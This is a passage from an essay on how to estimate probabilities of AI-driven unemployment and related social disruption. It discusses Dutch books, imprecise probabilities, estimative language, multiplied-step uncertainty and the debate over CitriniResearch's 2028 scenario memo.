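A Dutch book can be made with only two bets. Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if mass AI unemployment arrives by 2030, and, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. An opponent sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses ten cents whatever happens. If her prices added up to 90 cents, the opponent would buy both tickets from her and make the same profit.

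Scenarios with several steps leave more room for such mistakes. Say she gives 50% to "AI can do most office tasks by the end of 2027", 40% to mass unemployment if it can, and 30% to both happening. Her first two numbers imply 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% for both, so the 30% is too high. The opponent makes three trades at her own prices. He sells her a ticket on both events for 30 cents. He buys from her, for 40 cents, a ticket on mass unemployment that she refunds if AI cannot do the tasks. He also buys four-tenths of a ticket on AI being able to do them, for 20 cents. His gains and losses, in cents, are:

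| What happens | Ticket on both | Refundable ticket | Four-tenths ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the tasks, mass unemployment | −70 | +60 | +20 | +10 |
| AI can do the tasks, no mass unemployment | +30 | −40 | +20 | +10 |
| AI cannot do the tasks | +30 | 0 | −20 | +10 |

This proves that her numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. If she cut the 30% to 20%, she would be safe from the opponent but might still be badly mistaken about AI. The economist Ken Binmore makes this point about roulette in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017). A gambler who feels lucky can bet consistently on probabilities that differ from the wheel's real frequencies, and Savage's axioms give no reason to prefer the casino's figures to the gambler's. Binmore also objects to the assumption that people must be ready to take either side of any bet. He wonders whether any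 financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it.

Checking for consistency can still improve a judgement. In Binmore's reconstruction of Savage's approach, a person asks what she would believe after each possible course of events, finds that her answers conflict, and revises the ones she trusts least until they agree. Savage did this himself when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent. The forecaster above could do the same. She may decide that the two-step story persuaded her because it was vivid, and lower the 30%, or that 40% was too low for the second step, and raise it.

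Defenders of subjective probability add that people who start with different probabilities will converge as they see the same evidence, and they cite theorems to this effect. Binmore accepts these theorems where the evidence comes from a stable process with a true distribution to discover, although even there the speed of convergence depends on the starting probabilities. Two economists who disagree about how often recessions follow a sharp rise in interest rates could converge after enough recessions. For the transition to powerful AI, they would have only one case and would have to act before it was over.

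### Small worlds

Savage saw a limit to his own theory. Applied strictly, it would require a person to follow the proverb "look before you leap" by listing every state the world could be in and every policy she could adopt for the rest of her life, and choosing one policy now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way. People can instead cut a problem down to a "small world", a short list of states and acts, and choose among those acts. Savage had no rules for choosing a small world and considered it a matter of judgement and experience, though one on which people agree a good deal in practice.

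Binmore takes this as a prohibition, and reports Savage as saying that it would be ridiculous to use the theory outside a small world. In his book, however, Savage applies the word "ridiculous" to the attempt to plan everything in advance. He then defends working with artificially small worlds, so he apparently thought the theory could help with a large problem once someone had simplified it sensibly. Anyone who uses the theory for AI still has to defend the simplification, and Savage offers no method for doing that.

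Whatever Savage meant, Binmore's main argument is about what happens in a large world when something occurs that was not on anyone's list of possibilities, as in the financial crisis of 2007–08. A person then has to add new possibilities to her list, and she cannot use the rules for updating probabilities to work out how likely they are, because she never gave them a probability. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore counts macroeconomics among the large worlds, and that would include most scenarios of AI unemployment. In the 2017 paper, he mentions "Will economists soon be replaced by robots?" as a question that a complete theory of rational belief would answer, and says in a footnote that the London *Times* that day put the probability at exactly 42.9%.

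The argument is weaker against a forecast than against a plan. "US unemployment will exceed 10% in June 2028" and its negation together cover every possible future, including those that nobody has imagined. A surprise could make a forecaster's 5% look badly wrong, but it would still fit one of the two statements. A minister choosing a policy, however, has to list the acts open to her and the consequences of each, and an unforeseen kind of job or financial product could make that list useless. Loss of human influence is harder both to forecast and to plan for, because it has no agreed measure.

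Binmore also does not object to a starting probability that has worked well in similar problems. He thinks Bayesian decision theory (the usual name for Savage's approach) is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, but he rejects the claim that it is the only rational way to decide. His argument therefore shows that the axioms alone give other people no reason to adopt someone's probability for a large world, but not that such a probability is meaningless.

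### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) is a response to Cowen's call for radical agnosticism. Alexander argues that "we cannot know" is no reason for calm. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Few situations could be more uncertain, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless.

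Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three possible readings. The first is that things that kill all of humanity have a very low base rate. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than people, and using past cases instead brings back the reference class problem. The second is that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists a hundred such stories and only one is deadly, the danger seems to be 1%, and adding a hundred harmless stories would halve it. Alexander replies that the stories are not equally specific or equally likely, so counting them does not give the probability of extinction.

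The third version is that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID pandemic when, by his account, doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread between people and told everyone to relax. There was also no study showing that it could not spread. He argues that when evidence is missing on both sides, people have to make a best guess.

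Alexander then asks whether Cowen's phrase for extinction from AI, a "distant possibility", means 33% (Alexander's own estimate), 5–10% or 1%. He suspects that Cowen likes the phrase because it seems to admit the risk while also implying that people can stop worrying, which no single number could do. It is fair to ask for a number from someone who recommends a policy. Cowen wanted society to "take the plunge", which is easier to defend if the chance of extinction is 1% than if it is 33%. But Alexander supports his own 33% only by saying that he has thought about the question a lot, and Cowen's vagueness is not evidence for that estimate.

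### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander also makes the more ambitious claim in Astral Codex Ten that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. He argues that anyone who gives a different number must have some information and should explain it.

The idea applies the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one of them. The problem is that these probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. For example, a person might claim to know nothing about the US unemployment rate in June 2028.

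| How she divides the outcomes | Probability of "above 10%" |
|---|---|
| Above 10%; not above 10% | 1/2 |
| Below 5%; from 5% to 10%; above 10% | 1/3 |
| Below 3%; 3% up to 5%; 5% up to 7%; 7% to 10%; above 10% | 1/5 |

If she tries to avoid the problem by giving 50% to every statement separately, she exposes herself to a Dutch book. She gives 50% to each of the three outcomes in the second row, so she pays $1.50 for tickets on all of them and collects a dollar.

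The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose she knows only that AI will take over all present office work at a steady rate, and that this will take between 5 and 20 years. If she treats every length of time as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 10 years is 5/15, or one-third. But she could also describe the same facts as a rate of between 5% and 20% of the work per year. If she treats every rate as equally likely, the chance of a rate above 10%, which means taking less than 10 years, is 10/15, or two-thirds. She has no reason to prefer one calculation to the other.

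Alexander relies on this objection when he refuses to let Cowen count alien stories. Binmore adds that the principle assumes a known and final list of possibilities, and asks how someone could be so sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely its items are.

What Alexander was trying to say can be reasonably defended. Nobody has more reason to accept "bloxors are greeblic" than to accept its negation, and there is no obvious other way to divide the outcomes, so 50% does little harm. Unemployment is different because we know the past rates and something about how firms adopt technology, which is why 5% seems more sensible than 50%. Alexander's wider point is that a low probability needs such reasons as much as a high one does. Ignorance doesn't support "it will be fine" any more than "it will be a disaster", even though it doesn't justify 50% either.

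Knowledge can also help people choose a better division of the possible outcomes. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* discusses an article in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then consider the different ways people might be saved. The commentary presents this as a better division, and so a way to reach more justified probabilities.

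The method could be adapted to jobs by assuming that powerful AI causes mass unemployment unless something prevents it. Slow adoption might give workers time to move, but there might be a 0.4 chance that it does not. In that case, there might be a 0.5 chance that new kinds of work also fail to appear in time, and if both fail, a 0.6 chance that government hiring is too small to help. The probability of mass unemployment is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. These inputs are invented, but people can argue about each one using evidence on how quickly firms adopt software or how governments have hired in past recessions.

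### Numbers in place of words

A subjective probability may be useful even to people who do not share it, because they can see exactly what they disagree with. Molly Hickman, who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, made this case against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that everybody makes claims about the future, including those who call a risk "negligible", and that readers understand such words very differently.

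The classic evidence comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. Their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, even though they had gone over the text together and agreed on it.

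People interpret some probability words fairly consistently. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts' most common reading of "probably" was 75%, and 90% of them chose a figure within ten points of that. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within ten points of the most common answer. Policy officers consistently gave lower figures than analysts did. An organisation can agree to use only the words that people interpret consistently.

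Kent first matched eleven phrases expressing likelihood with eleven sets of odds, then reduced them to five because he decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points. Colleagues he called "the poets" complained of bogus precision. According to the introduction to a later reprint, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail.

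For AI, Kent's words would fail mainly at low probabilities. If one forecaster gives unemployment above 10% a 3% chance and another gives it a 10% chance, both would have to write "almost certainly not", although the second thinks it more than three times as likely. The chart also has no words to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

Kent still reserved the word "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. He described how officials pressed for estimates of these too. If the analysts said they could not predict how many missiles China would have in 1970, the official would reply that he needed the figure for his planning and would otherwise have to ask someone who knew less. The analysts usually gave in and labelled the result an assumption for planning. An AI researcher is in much the same position when a minister asks her for a probability.

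Hickman also argues that numbers let people track how opinions change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, newspaper readers saw one article saying that Moscow probably would not attack, another saying flatly that it would not, and a statement by President Biden that an invasion was a "distinct possibility", a phrase Kent had wanted to ban. The numbers were easier to follow. But this is a single case that Hickman picked after the event, so it can't show that the 34% or the 70% was well calibrated.

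Another of her examples concerns two people who disagree about the probability of extinction from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person's estimate jumps to one in a thousand, while the second person's rises only to 10.2%. Their reactions differ because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%, so comparing the reactions reveals where the two already disagreed.

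The first person's numbers are slightly inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would put extinction at one in a thousand after it, this path alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her original estimate of one in a million. Hickman describes the jump as tenfold, and a tenfold jump, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The mistake is small, but it supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" before the attack and "small" after it.

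Hickman's remaining reason is accountability. Forecasters who publish numbers about the pace of AI can build a track record, and someone repeatedly surprised by progress should lose credibility when she calls AI hype. This works for short-range questions about what AI systems can do, but it is unclear whether skill at answering them carries over to questions about society. Hickman thinks the exact distribution of extinction estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe.

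### Whether doing nothing implies a probability

Many defenders of subjective probability argue that people who refuse to give a probability still have to act, and that their actions reveal one. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a retraining scheme that would prevent $20 billion of losses if AI causes mass unemployment and would achieve nothing otherwise. The scheme is worth its cost if the probability of mass unemployment is above 5% ($1 billion divided by $20 billion). A government that spends nothing behaves as if the probability were lower. On this argument, ministers who say that nobody can know the odds have already made a judgement about them without defending it.

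This is a strong argument against treating inaction as neutral, but the minister's decision, like the choice of the saucer, shows only a range in which her probability lies. A minister who puts the probability at 4% acts the same way as one who puts it at one in a million. An observer also has to know how much the minister thinks the scheme would prevent in losses. If she thinks it would prevent only $2 billion, her break-even probability is 50%, and she could reject the scheme while thinking mass unemployment 40% likely.

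She may also be following a rule that does not use probabilities. If she wants to make the worst case as mild as possible, she will spend the billion as long as mass unemployment is possible, whether its probability is 1% or 90%. Another minister might do what other governments do, which Keynes thought was how people usually cope with such uncertainty.

An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 shows that people's choices can be incompatible with any single set of probabilities. Binmore describes an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black because they want to avoid unknown odds, and they have the same reason to prefer red to white. If their choices reveal probabilities, they must think black and white each have a chance of less than one-third. But black and white together make up two-thirds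 of the balls, and two numbers below one-third cannot add up to two-thirds.

Savage could reply that such people are making a mistake and should revise their choices, as he revised his. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that this defence fails because Savage's case for how people *ought* to choose relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. Binmore, however, reports that he and others found little aversion to unknown odds in urn experiments when they gave people less reason to suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. A minister deciding about AI has no such reassurance, and she knows much less about the odds than someone who can count the balls in an urn.

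She can therefore decline to give a number without secretly having one. She should still be able to state the rule she is using instead, because "nobody knows the odds" supports spending the billion as much as keeping it.

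## The view that only ranges and rankings are justified

A minister may be sure that AI pushing US unemployment above 10% is more likely than six coin tosses all landing heads (1.6%) and less likely than one toss landing heads (50%), but have no view on where in between it falls. Some philosophers and statisticians think she should give only that range. A range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number is called an imprecise probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea in the 1970s, the statistician Peter Walley gave it a full mathematical treatment in 1991, and James Joyce defended it in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes the idea's long history and growing popularity.

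If the minister's evidence supports no range narrower than 2% to 30%, her beliefs can be pictured as those of a committee. Each member has exact and consistent probabilities that fit the evidence, and the minister believes whatever they all agree on. They all put the event above 1%, so she does too. Some put it above 10% and others below, so she has no opinion on whether it is above 10%. Walley also explained ranges in terms of bets. The minister would pay up to 2 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, would sell one for 30 cents or more, and would not trade at prices in between. This drops the assumption Binmore objected to, that people must be ready to take either side of any bet.

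Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information, so even a careful thinker's probability may stay imprecise until new information arrives. Wilson and colleagues extend their comparison with coin tosses to ranges, so that "between 25% and 50%" means at least as likely as two heads in a row and no more likely than heads on a single toss.

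But the ends of the range are hard to justify. If the evidence is too poor to favour 10% over 12%, it probably can't favour stopping at 30% over stopping at 33%. Another problem is that informative news can widen the range. Suppose some news is twice as likely if mass unemployment is coming as it is otherwise. Every committee member doubles her odds, so the 2% becomes about 4% and the 30% becomes about 46%. A minister who tried to be completely open-minded by using a range from 0 to 100% could never learn anything, because the members at 0 and 100% would not move.

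### Known and unknown odds

The urn that Ellsberg proposed in 1961 gives the best-known reason for taking ranges seriously. In the version above, with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Ellsberg added a second choice, between betting on "red or white" and betting on "black or white". Most people now choose "black or white", because they know that exactly 20 balls win. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since adding white to each side should not change which side is better. Ranges do fit them:

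| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or white | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or white | 2/3 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible probability of winning chooses red the first time and "black or white" the second. She is being cautious about odds she does not know and has made no mistake in arithmetic.

It is less clear how a cautious government should act. The retraining scheme in the last section cost $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of losses if mass unemployment came. If the probability of mass unemployment is between 2% and 30%, doing nothing has an expected cost of between $0.4 billion and $6 billion. A minister who compares the highest expected cost of doing nothing, $6 billion, with the $1 billion cost of the scheme will fund it. Another minister with the same range might keep the present policy unless every probability in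 the range favours a change. She will not fund the scheme, because at 2% it costs more than the losses it is expected to prevent. Both rules are reasonable, and the range provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the Princeton philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range of probabilities. He uses a variant of the Dutch book in which someone turns down two bets that together guarantee a gain. The stakes here are chosen to suit the range of 2% to 30%.

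| Bet | Unemployment passes 10% because of AI | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| A: sell a $100 ticket for $15 | −$85 | +$15 |
| B: buy a $100 ticket for $10 | +$90 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The minister knows that she will be offered both bets, one straight after the other, and that she will learn nothing about unemployment in between. At a probability of 2%, bet A gains $13 on average and bet B loses $8. At 30%, bet A loses $15 and bet B gains $20. Her committee disagrees about each bet, so a permissive rule, which allows anything that some member approves of, lets her refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5. If she had a single probability, she would not refuse both, because she would accept A if it were below 15% and B if it were above 10%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

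The obvious reply is that she should consider the bets together and take both. Elga answers that whatever she did about bet A, taking bet B leaves her with $90 more if unemployment passes 10% and $10 less if it does not. If she cares only about money, her earlier choice should make no difference to whether she takes bet B.

Bradley and Steele (*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, 2014) reply that Elga assumes too much about rationality, and that someone who uses a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler (*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*) shows that at least one theory of how to choose using ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

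She could also act on the midpoint of her range, 16%, and accept bet B. But using midpoints can expose her to a Dutch book again. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen and each has a range of 20% to 60%, the midpoints add up to 120%.

Refusing both of Elga's bets is less serious than accepting a Dutch book, because the minister misses a gain of $5 but loses nothing. Elga's argument is a stronger objection to the permissive rule than to the claim that evidence sometimes supports only a range, because she could plan her decisions sensibly without having an exact belief about unemployment.

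### One number and its resilience

Some forecasters prefer to give a single number and report separately how far new evidence would probably move it, which they call its resilience. A forecaster who says "10%, but I'd expect to move by six points if I worked on it for another day" is reporting low resilience. Only movement due to evidence or further thought counts, so the forum post *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* excludes, for instance, the chance that a brain injury will ruin the forecaster's judgement.

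The case for this proposal is that vague forecasts lose information. When researchers rounded forecasts from large tournaments into seven categories, the Brier scores became significantly worse, even for mediocre forecasters. Rounding also causes errors in later calculations. If a forecaster rounds 12% down to 10% and then multiplies it by other numbers, the result is a sixth too low.

Two people can give the same probability with very different resilience. Carla thinks there is an even chance that firms are replacing office workers quickly. She puts the probability of unemployment above 10% at 19% if they are and 1% if they are not. Dev agrees on the even chance, but he expects the government to step in, so his two figures are 11% and 9%. Both arrive at an overall probability of 10%, and both would pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if unemployment goes above 10%.

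Suppose a bad jobs report then comes out, and that such a report had a 40% chance of appearing if firms are replacing workers quickly and a 10% chance if they are not. Carla and Dev both raise the probability of quick replacement from 50% to 80%. Carla's forecast rises to 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 1% = 15.4%, while Dev's rises only to 10.6%. Without a bad report, Carla's forecast would have fallen to 8.2%. She knew beforehand that her forecast would change but not in which direction, and the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, averaged to zero. If she were considering a scheme with a break-even probability of 12%, she would have a good reason to wait for the report, but Dev would not.

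A range such as "between 2% and 30%" conveys a forecast's resilience badly, because readers cannot tell whether it covers every number the evidence allows, the numbers the forecaster might reach after more work, or the opinions of different experts. If she instead says how far she expects her forecasts to move, readers can later compare that with how far they moved. But this proposal assumes that she has a central number, which defenders of ranges deny. Carla's "even chance" of quick replacement may have no more support than 40% or 60%. If she would give a different number each time someone asked, a range describes her opinion more accurately.

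### Uncertainty in a chain of steps

Doubts about the inputs have a surprising effect when a forecaster multiplies them. Take the earlier chain in which AI becomes able to do most office tasks, firms dismiss staff, and unemployment passes 10%. Suppose that the probability of each step is either 90% or 10%, that the forecaster has no idea which, and that the three are unrelated. The average for each step is 50%, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

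| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The eight products also average 12.5%, but seven of them are below that figure and half are below 1%. High and low values do not cancel out when multiplied, because a step at 10% cuts the product by nine-tenths and no later step can raise it, even at 100%.

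In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022) applied this to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI risk. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's report. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, which gives the few high results much less weight than an ordinary average, was 1.6%.

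That 1.6% would be a poor number to bet on. In the three-step example, the geometric mean of the products is 2.7%, but someone who sold tickets that pay $100 if all three steps happen for $2.70 each would lose an average of almost $10 per ticket, because in one case in eight the probability is 73%. The fair price is the ordinary average, $12.50. Bates puts little weight on the 1.6% and cares more about the spread of results.

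The spread shows where research would be useful. The forecaster in the example would lower her forecast from 12.5% to 2.5% if she learned that one step had a probability of 10%, and raise it to 22.5% if she learned that the step's probability was 90%. Bates therefore advises funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and in particular whether people could contain an AI that misbehaved.

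Bates's result depends on the steps being unrelated. If the three steps in the example were either all at 90% or all at 10%, the average would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%, and the probability would be 73% in half the cases. By combining answers from different people, he removed any such correlation, although someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next. The result also depends on every step being necessary. If there were three separate routes to mass unemployment, any one of which was enough, and each had a probability of either 90% or 10%, the average would be 87.5%, and half the cases would be above 99%. AI could disrupt employment in several ways, so uncertainty does not necessarily make the typical risk lower than the average.

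### Why the estimates spread so widely

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries to explain why estimates of extinction risk can differ by many orders of magnitude. Some of the reasons matter less for social disruption. For example, the probability of an unprecedented event has no natural lower limit, so a guess can be wrong by a factor of a million, whereas a forecaster of unemployment can start from the 5% base rate. But several of the other reasons apply to both extinction and social disruption.

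One problem is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. People have a better sense of unemployment than of extinction, so the wording of a question about jobs should matter less, but it could still matter.

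Another problem is what titotal calls humility bias. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might say it would be overconfident to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The same mistake can affect the top of a range. Someone who writes "up to 30%" only because a lower figure would seem overconfident is treating ignorance as evidence.

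Long chains of steps cause errors too. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. According to titotal, the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, because a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

Finally, people copy one another's estimates. If a well-known thinker says 5%, others may settle near 5%, and their agreement then looks like independent confirmation. A range collected from experts can therefore be much narrower than the evidence supports.

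titotal concludes that extinction estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, which would be too harsh a verdict on forecasts of unemployment.

### Outcomes missing from the list

Even an honest range covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this limit the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mostly need to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows", and propose a way to move events from the third group to the second.

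One proposal is modelled on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, in a wind of stated speed and direction. Under the proposal, one group would write equally detailed stories about AI. A story about jobs might describe three large banks dismissing 40% of their office staff in one spring, followed by missed mortgage payments in particular cities. A separate group would work as insurance underwriters do, estimating how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would combine their figures with estimates for events that have occurred, publish the results and begin another round.

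The formal analysis starts from the fact that the expected yearly loss from an event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An event that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Now take an analyst who does not invent scenarios systematically, and who has a probability π of thinking of this event anyway. On average her estimate is too low by

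(1 − π) × frequency × average cost

If π is one-quarter, the shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. She also underestimates how much losses vary. If analysts like her gradually get better at imagining such events on their own, the proposal helps most in the early rounds.

These results depend on the underwriters' judgment, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth. If the underwriters took an impossible event seriously, an analyst who ignored it would count as biased. The paper also considers the case where anxiety leads both groups to exaggerate. The process can then push estimated losses past the point at which a regulator would halt AI, while an analyst who never speculated might avoid the error. Separating the groups helps if the underwriters are sceptical enough to give a frightening but implausible story a low frequency,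 and the model assumes they are.

Terrorism insurance offers little evidence that underwriters could estimate these probabilities, because in the Atlanta exercise they mainly estimate losses, and the probability is harder to estimate. Specifying the exact corner and minute of a bombing makes the losses easier to work out, but it also makes that particular bombing extremely unlikely. Underwriters would therefore have to estimate how often similar attacks occur and decide how similar an attack must be to count, which is the reference class problem again.

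The paper reports no trial of the method on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it. The model also deliberately leaves out slow changes and treats catastrophes as sudden, independent events. This description fits a stock market crash fairly well, but not a gradual loss of human influence.

### Rankings without numbers

People can sometimes justify ranking one outcome as more likely than another even if they cannot give a probability for either. The ranking is safest when one outcome includes the other. Unemployment above 10% for any reason is at least as likely as unemployment above 10% because of AI. The whole sequence of events in CitriniResearch's memo cannot be more likely than its ending alone.

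A forecaster can also rank two outcomes whose probability ranges overlap if both depend on the same uncertain event. Suppose that mass unemployment and a banking crisis would both require AI to replace office workers quickly, and that the probability of this is somewhere between 4% and 60%. If it happens, the forecaster expects mass unemployment with a probability of 50% and a banking crisis with a probability of 30%. Her overall ranges, 2% to 30% for unemployment and 1.2% to 18% for the crisis, overlap a great deal, but unemployment is more likely whatever the probability of quick replacement. To justify this ranking, she only has to defend the claim that quick replacement is more likely to lead to mass unemployment than to a banking crisis.

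Comparing mass unemployment with a loss of human influence is harder. People could lose influence through politics or culture while most of them kept their jobs, so the two outcomes do not share one main uncertainty. Members of the forecaster's committee would disagree about which is more likely, so she should decline to rank them. Keynes thought that many pairs of probabilities could not be compared.

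If a forecaster could rank an event by likelihood against every possible result of tossing coins, her rankings would determine an exact probability. Defenders of ranges think that for some of those results she will be unable to say which is likelier, and that the range covers the probabilities of those results.

A ranking is enough for a minister choosing between two schemes that cost the same and would prevent equal losses. She cannot use it to decide whether either scheme is worth a billion dollars. If the less likely disaster would do ten times as much damage, she also needs to know whether it is half as likely as the other or a hundredth as likely.

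## Whether common-sense reasoning about society is evidence

Some people call these probabilities guesses, some trust informed judgement, and some accept only ranges. They disagree about whether common-sense reasoning about society is evidence at all, what an explicit model adds to it, and what to learn from how forecasts made without models have turned out.

Common-sense projection uses everyday knowledge of people and institutions, together with visible trends, to work out what is likely to follow. CitriniResearch's memo about 2028 relies almost entirely on this method. Within weeks, economists had attacked the memo and traders had priced its scenario, so it is a good test of how much weight such reasoning deserves.

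### The memo and its critics

CitriniResearch, an investment research firm founded by James van Geelen in 2023, published the memo with Alap Shah on 22 February 2026. It is written as a report from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen 38%. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the memo's spiral of dismissals and falling sales. Companies spend the wages they save on more AI, which lets them dismiss more workers. Well-paid borrowers lose their salaries and default on their share of $13 trillion of home mortgages. Software companies that borrowed heavily also default, because their customers now build their own software with AI. The memo calls the economy's output "Ghost GDP" because it keeps growing while the income from it goes to the owners of computing power instead of ordinary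 shoppers.

CitriniResearch calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and hopes to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. Investors were nervous anyway. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), that week's market dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published piece of fiction. But the dip is weak evidence about jobs in 2028, because an investor who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell if she expects others to believe it.

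Frank Flight wrote the best-known rebuttal for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Economists including Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen were also critical. Most of Flight's objections concern the mechanism:

- **Current data.** Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and a survey found that daily use of generative AI at work was not rising much.
- **Speed.** AI may help to improve itself, but firms do not adopt it at the same pace. Adoption of past technologies started slowly, sped up as costs fell, and levelled off.
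- **Cost.** Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than firms now use. Demand would push up its price, and wherever computing became dearer than a person, the person would keep the job.
- **Demand.** Cheaper production lowers prices, which leaves consumers with more to spend. Owners also spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Flight argues that the spiral needs wages to collapse while owners spend nothing.

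The objection about demand is the most important, and Flight overstates it. Suppose a company stops paying $100 in wages, of which its staff would have spent $95. If the owners spend $60 of the extra profit and invest another $20, total spending falls by $15 rather than $95. A spiral would therefore be far weaker than the memo implies, but spending still falls whenever owners spend and invest less of each dollar than workers would have spent. Whether lower prices and interest rates would make up the $15 depends on how large their effects are, which neither side can determine from a story.

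Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* leaned towards the critics, but he also published a point in the memo's favour from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Allen told Armstrong that he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s. This makes it plausible that workers could gain little from AI for a long time, but it gives much less support to a crash within 28 months.

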